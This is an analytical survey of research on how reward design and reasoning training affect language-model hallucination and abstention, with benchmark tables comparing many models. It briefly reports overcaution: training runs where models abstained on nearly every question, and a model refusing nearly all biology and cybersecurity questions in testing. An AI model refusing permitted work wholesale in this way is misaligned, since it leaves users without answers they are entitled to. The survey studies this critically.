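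The score a model gets for abstaining during training affects how often it abstains. In a test where Llama could consult documents, Wei and colleagues found that it abstained on 15% of questions when training deducted half a point for abstaining, and on 34% when training added half a point. Its accuracy was about 58% with the deduction and 51% with the bonus.

A fixed penalty can also make a model too cautious. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs in which models came to abstain on nearly every question. Abstaining scores best whenever none of a model's attempts at a question is correct, which is common on hard questions. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all score the same and the model stops learning.

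### Mathematics training and unanswerable questions

Most RLVR uses math or code problems, so any effect on how models guess about facts has to carry over from those subjects. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested whether they still refused questions that have no answer.

They made many of these test questions by having o3-mini alter ordinary problems so that they no longer had a definite answer. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The problem gives the average of the remaining numbers and asks which number was erased. The altered version omits "starting from 1", so many answers are possible. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

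Refusal rates fell for all four models after standard training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax. They then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the original problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for replying "I don't know" to those. Each cell below gives the result after standard training, then after the mixed training.

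| | Refusals: unanswerable maths | Refusals: unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy: MATH-500 | Accuracy: AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

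Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions with little loss of accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Their accuracy fell more on the AMC, but that set has only 40 problems, so the estimate is less precise. The smallest model barely learned to refuse unanswerable maths problems until they made up 30% of its training. The comparison uses the same starting model before and after training, but the test counts a refusal only if the final answer is "I don't know", so a model that explained what was missing in other words would fail.

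Shi and colleagues used only unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and measured accuracy only in mathematics. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would therefore get the same high score on the factual questions. The researchers' reward also still encourages guessing when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know. For example, a model that didn't know what year John Mylopoulos became an AAAI fellow would earn no more for saying "I don't know" than for giving a wrong year.

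### How much depends on the starting model

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more widely, using 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, some about recent events and some with missing details. In one question, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs. When abstaining was the right response, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from.

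Those two comparisons hold the starting model fixed, but they provide little evidence about rewards because the developers made both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning, training them to imitate reasoning traces from stronger models. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training, provides better evidence about RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during the two earlier stages and got worse after RLVR on mathematics and instructions with checkable results. Comparing these versions isolates the RLVR stage, though only in one family of models.

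The models sometimes gave definite answers after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but failed to abstain. So some failures may come from how models have learned to respond when uncertain. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning also made models more likely to call software tools that didn't exist, which is a different problem from inventing facts.

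In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied recall itself. They grouped reasoning models by training method and compared each with an ordinary model on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table shows most of their comparisons, with accuracy for the ordinary model or mode first. The last column shows whether the reasoning model was trained from that ordinary model.

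| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Starting model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% | No, but they share a base |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% | No, same trained weights |
| | GLM-4-9B → GLM-Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% | No |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% | Yes |
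| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% | Yes |
| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% | Yes |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% | Yes |
| Examples only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% | Yes |
| | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% | Yes |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% | Yes |

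Yao and colleagues conclude that combining both kinds of training reduces hallucination and that using either alone increases it. The comparisons behind the first claim are weak. Only GLM-Z1-32B is compared with the model it was trained from, and its gain on SimpleQA is small enough to be due to chance. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same weights twice, so it measures the effect of thinking, not training.

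The losses from reinforcement learning alone are larger, and the comparisons are cleaner. But some of these models failed in ways that have little to do with memory. When asked for a line from a television series, DeepMath-Zero repeated versions of the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit. About 15% of its wrong TriviaQA responses showed this kind of repetition, and another 4% gave an answer that didn't match the reasoning. By a rough calculation, these two problems could explain at most 12 or 13 points of its 20-point loss.

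The choice of ordinary model for comparison also matters. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was slightly more accurate on TriviaQA than the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B. And because Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, a model that declined more questions would appear to hallucinate more. Their results are good evidence that reasoning training doesn't affect recall uniformly, but they don't establish which training method is best, because Yao and colleagues trained none of the models themselves and the training data differed along with the method.

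### Training on facts instead of mathematics

Rewarding right answers can also improve recall if the training questions are about facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) showed this in three models, which they told to answer immediately, without any reasoning text, both before and after training. They removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions.

On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23% to 37% for OLMo 2 7B and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5 7B. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers helped much less, and slightly lowered Llama's score. None of the methods meaningfully improved accuracy on SimpleQA, probably because the models rarely gave a right answer for training to reward.

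The researchers also sampled many answers to each question. After training, one or two attempts found the right answer about as often as 16 or 32 attempts had before. With 256 attempts, the models did almost as well before training as after. Training therefore seems mostly to have made the models more likely to give right answers they could already produce, which makes them more reliable for someone who asks only once. Of the questions a model had first got wrong, training fixed about half of those it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, and 6–13% of those it had answered correctly in none.

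Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the test requires, although the gains also carried over to other sets of questions. Yang and colleagues don't report abstentions in their main results. Their reward gave no credit for declining, so the training could have made the models worse at declining questions they can't answer.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the reasoning as well. They suspected that models trained mainly on mathematics and code don't reason as well as they could about facts, and first tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt. This raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions, even though the model was already reasoning. The average gain across four models was 0.8 points.

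The phrase didn't help three of the models with mathematics, which fits the idea that they already reasoned well there. But GPT-5.2 improved by 1.2 points in mathematics, at least as much as it did on either set of factual questions. Default reasoning about facts therefore has a little room for improvement, but it isn't clear that the problem is specific to facts.

Training made a bigger difference. Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b by rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA questions, then tested it on other question sets. The middle column shows a version trained to imitate its own successful reasoning.

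| Accuracy | Before training | Imitating its own correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

In these scores, an answer counts as correct if it contains the right name, even with a few extra words. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose by 27 points instead of 10, but much of that gain must come from learning to answer in the expected form. The SimpleQA gain isn't statistically significant. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5%.

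The average trace grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. When training fixed an error, the model often just named the right answer earlier, without reasoning better first. Ma and Hewitt say the model sometimes seems simply to guess more accurately. Training on facts can therefore improve recall with hardly any more reasoning. But this experiment also used a reward that never favours abstaining, and the paper doesn't report how often the model declined.

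### Rewarding abstention when every attempt fails

In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward abstention only when a model lacks the knowledge to answer. The model reasons, judges whether its reasoning is reliable, and then answers or says "I don't know". During training, it attempts each question 16 times. Abstaining earns a reward if every attempt fails and a penalty if at least one succeeds.

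On MATH, a set of competition problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B answered every question and got 50% wrong. The REIN version declined to answer 16.5% and got 33% wrong, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.9% against 49.8%. Across two models and four tests, REIN models declined 5% to 18.5% of questions. Their accuracy was 0.2 to 2.6 points lower than that of versions that learned to judge their reasoning but not to abstain, a small loss compared with the errors the REIN models avoided.

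The main tests cover mathematics and common sense, and the rule for rewarding abstention looks less suitable for obscure facts. Suppose a model names the right year in 5% of its attempts. At least one of 16 attempts will be right 56% of the time, and when that happens, training penalizes the model for abstaining, even though a single answer would be wrong 95% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random will almost always be right at least once. Requiring several correct attempts before penalizing abstention would better suit a user who asks only once.

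### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, noticed that reasoning models often continue long after finding that a question lacks necessary information. In the models they examined, at most about a quarter of the trace came before that discovery. They designed a reward that discourages the rest:

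reward = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n.

Here a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model first identifies missing information in sentence 5 of 20 and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it instead stops reasoning at sentence 5 and abstains, it earns 1.

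The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Correct abstention improved by about 15 points according to the paper's summary, or 17.5 according to its results section. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simpler penalty on length shortened the reasoning much further but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

The shorter reasoning probably did not cause the better abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained models with no reward for brevity, and those models improved at abstaining too while losing only 2 points of accuracy. Their average trace on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. Abstention probably improved mainly because all the training runs rewarded models for abstaining on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the data. The brevity reward saved computation with almost no further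 loss of performance.

The method also depends on the question missing information that the model can identify as missing. A question about the year of Mylopoulos's award is complete, but the model may not know the answer. To apply the same reward to such questions, researchers would need to tell when further reasoning has stopped retrieving facts the model learned, which is much harder to judge from the text of a trace.

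## Error rates of released models

Developers seldom publish the rewards they use in training, so outsiders mostly have to judge a released model by its test results. The results in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the safety document for two reasoning models released in April 2025, did much to make people ask whether reasoning models invent more facts. The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the card's section on hallucinations was "gaining a lot of attention".

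### More claims from o3

OpenAI compared the new models with o1, its earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people. The "not attempted" figures below are 100% minus the other two figures.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: not attempted | 37% | 8% | 16% |
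| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA: not attempted | 9% | 0% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but also got more questions right. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", some of them accurate and some not, and said more research was needed to find the cause. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

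The numbers fit this explanation. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. About 41% of these extra answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. On SimpleQA, where o1 already answered nine questions in ten, o3 was two percentage points more accurate. Much of o3's gain on PersonQA may therefore have come from answering more often. By these figures, o3 is the better choice for PersonQA only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the credit for a right one.

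This calculation assumes that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, which the card doesn't specify. If it is instead a share of the questions each model answered, o3 still answered far more PersonQA questions than o1 (88% versus 56%).

The comparison provides little evidence about reasoning itself. All three are reasoning models, and the card doesn't report how much each one wrote before answering. The step from o1 to o3 also involved new training, which could have made the model more likely to guess regardless of how long its traces were.

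Later results for OpenAI's models look far better, mostly because the tests differ. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search, but with search the test no longer measures recall. It also cites a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, for the GPT-5 family without browsing. That rate is a share of individual claims, so it can't be compared with o3's 51% on SimpleQA.

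### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

An independent tester can at least give every model the same questions. AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues used a system built on GPT-5 to write them from authoritative sources and discard any that were ambiguous or too easy. They give the models no tools. In the prompt, they ask for only the answer and explain that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

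The grader has a category for partially correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and s partially correct, and the model doesn't attempt n questions, then

score = 100(c − i)/(c + i + s + n), and

hallucination rate = i/(i + s + n).

A model that declines every question scores zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first results, from November 2025. GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy.

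Multiplying this rate by 1 minus the accuracy gives the hallucination ratio, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. GPT-5's rate of 81% gives a ratio of 49%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If reasoning then helps it correctly answer 20 of the questions it had declined, it still makes 20 errors, but the rate rises to 67% because there are now only 30 questions it didn't get right. Someone using this rate to judge whether reasoning makes recall less reliable could mistake an improvement for harm.

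A low rate can be just as misleading. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model answering without reasoning. Such a model presumably knows few of the answers and declines nearly every question.

### The Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families

The October 2026 update of the test, version 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The table gives results from both. The hallucination ratios and the other figures marked "about" are calculated.

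| | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Hallucination ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max effort | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max effort | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max effort | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |

The hallucination rate rose by nine points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and Artificial Analysis noted in September 2026 that the two effects cancelled out.

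Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Fable 5.1 scores higher when errors carry no penalty, while Carbon scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about half the points that a right answer gains. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new leaderboard, 4%. It was not among the three highest scorers, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. These figures are from the start of November 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

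Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate at max effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining. GPT-6 Astra declined much more often, and it also used fewer tokens across the firm's wider set of tests.

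Two effort levels of one model make a better comparison, but most of the published pairs are from the top of the effort range. On version 1, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5 at 37 with max effort and 35 with the level below. Accuracy was 61% and 60%, so about 24% and 25% of all answers were wrong. The scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 differ by about one point within each pair. When Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 0.005, presumably on a scale where a perfect score is 1. That equals less than half a point on the scale used here, so a one-point gap could be chance. Opus 5's two-point gap is a little more convincing, and it favours more reasoning.

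The full range of effort is much wider. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the firm's general index, the model produced 10.3 million tokens and scored 43 at low effort, and produced 54.3 million and scored 57 at max. Most of that index covers coding, science and office work, so the higher score doesn't show that recall improved. The default setting is medium, so someone who never changes it isn't using the configuration that tops the leaderboards.

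### Long answers with citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Many call for a long answer, whereas a question about an award needs only a name. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. After each of its first two answers, another language model asks a follow-up question, so every conversation has three answers.

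A judging system then looks up the sources, including full papers, and counts a claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one claim cited the SimpleQA paper but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when Wei and colleagues had required answers that don't change. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. For coding, Fan and colleagues instead count a whole response as a hallucination if it contains an invented package or function.

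Averaged over the four subjects, thinking lowered the hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2 (75.8% without thinking, 76.8% with). Web search lowered the rate more, to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Even with search, models often cited a real source for something it didn't contain. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking and search got the reference wrong for 6% of its claims and the content wrong for 52%.

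Fan and colleagues also varied the effort level on the legal questions, checking up to five claims from each answer.

| | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: hallucination rate | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2: claims checked | 1,267 | 1,449 | 1,472 | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: hallucination rate | – | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: claims checked | – | 1,184 | 1,389 | 1,454 |

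GPT-5.2 had a much lower error rate with a little reasoning than with none. The rises and falls in its error rate with more reasoning are harder to interpret, because the claims come from only 100 conversations and errors tend to cluster within a conversation.

Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate hardly changed, but its answers contained more claims at high effort. Among the claims checked, about 650 were hallucinations at high effort, compared with about 550 at low effort. The full increase may be larger, because at most five claims per answer were checked. Longer reasoning could therefore be worse for a reader who cares about the number of false statements in an answer, even though each statement is about as reliable as before.

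In a side experiment closer to closed-book recall, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. Models declined to answer more often about the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen traces of those in training. GPT-5.2 declined more often with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's model tended to decline less often with thinking.

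### Why a ranking can't isolate reasoning

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both ran at max effort, yet their hallucination rates differed by 41 points. Differences in training are a likely cause, and they could easily outweigh any effect of reasoning in comparisons of models from different companies. Model size also matters, though Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were generally more accurate without consistently having lower hallucination rates. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the company can adjust for it.

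Safety rules can also change a score. Claude Fable 5 passes some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis reported in June 2026 that this happened on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. Fable 5's listed score therefore partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one including the fallback answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity, and those refusals don't show whether the model remembers the facts.

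The testing conditions also differ. Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and others at zero, so reasoning models' answers vary more from run to run. It also allows reasoning models more output. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the original AA-Omniscience questions, which GPT-5 wrote, might favour or disadvantage models from the same family.

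Published figures for a single model can also change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 at launch, while Artificial Analysis gave 63.6% in September. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported 50% for Opus 5, but that model's later accuracy and score imply about 62%. A change in the questions, grading or settings could explain both shifts. Comparing one model's launch figure with another's later figure could therefore create a gap of around ten points unrelated to either model's reasoning.
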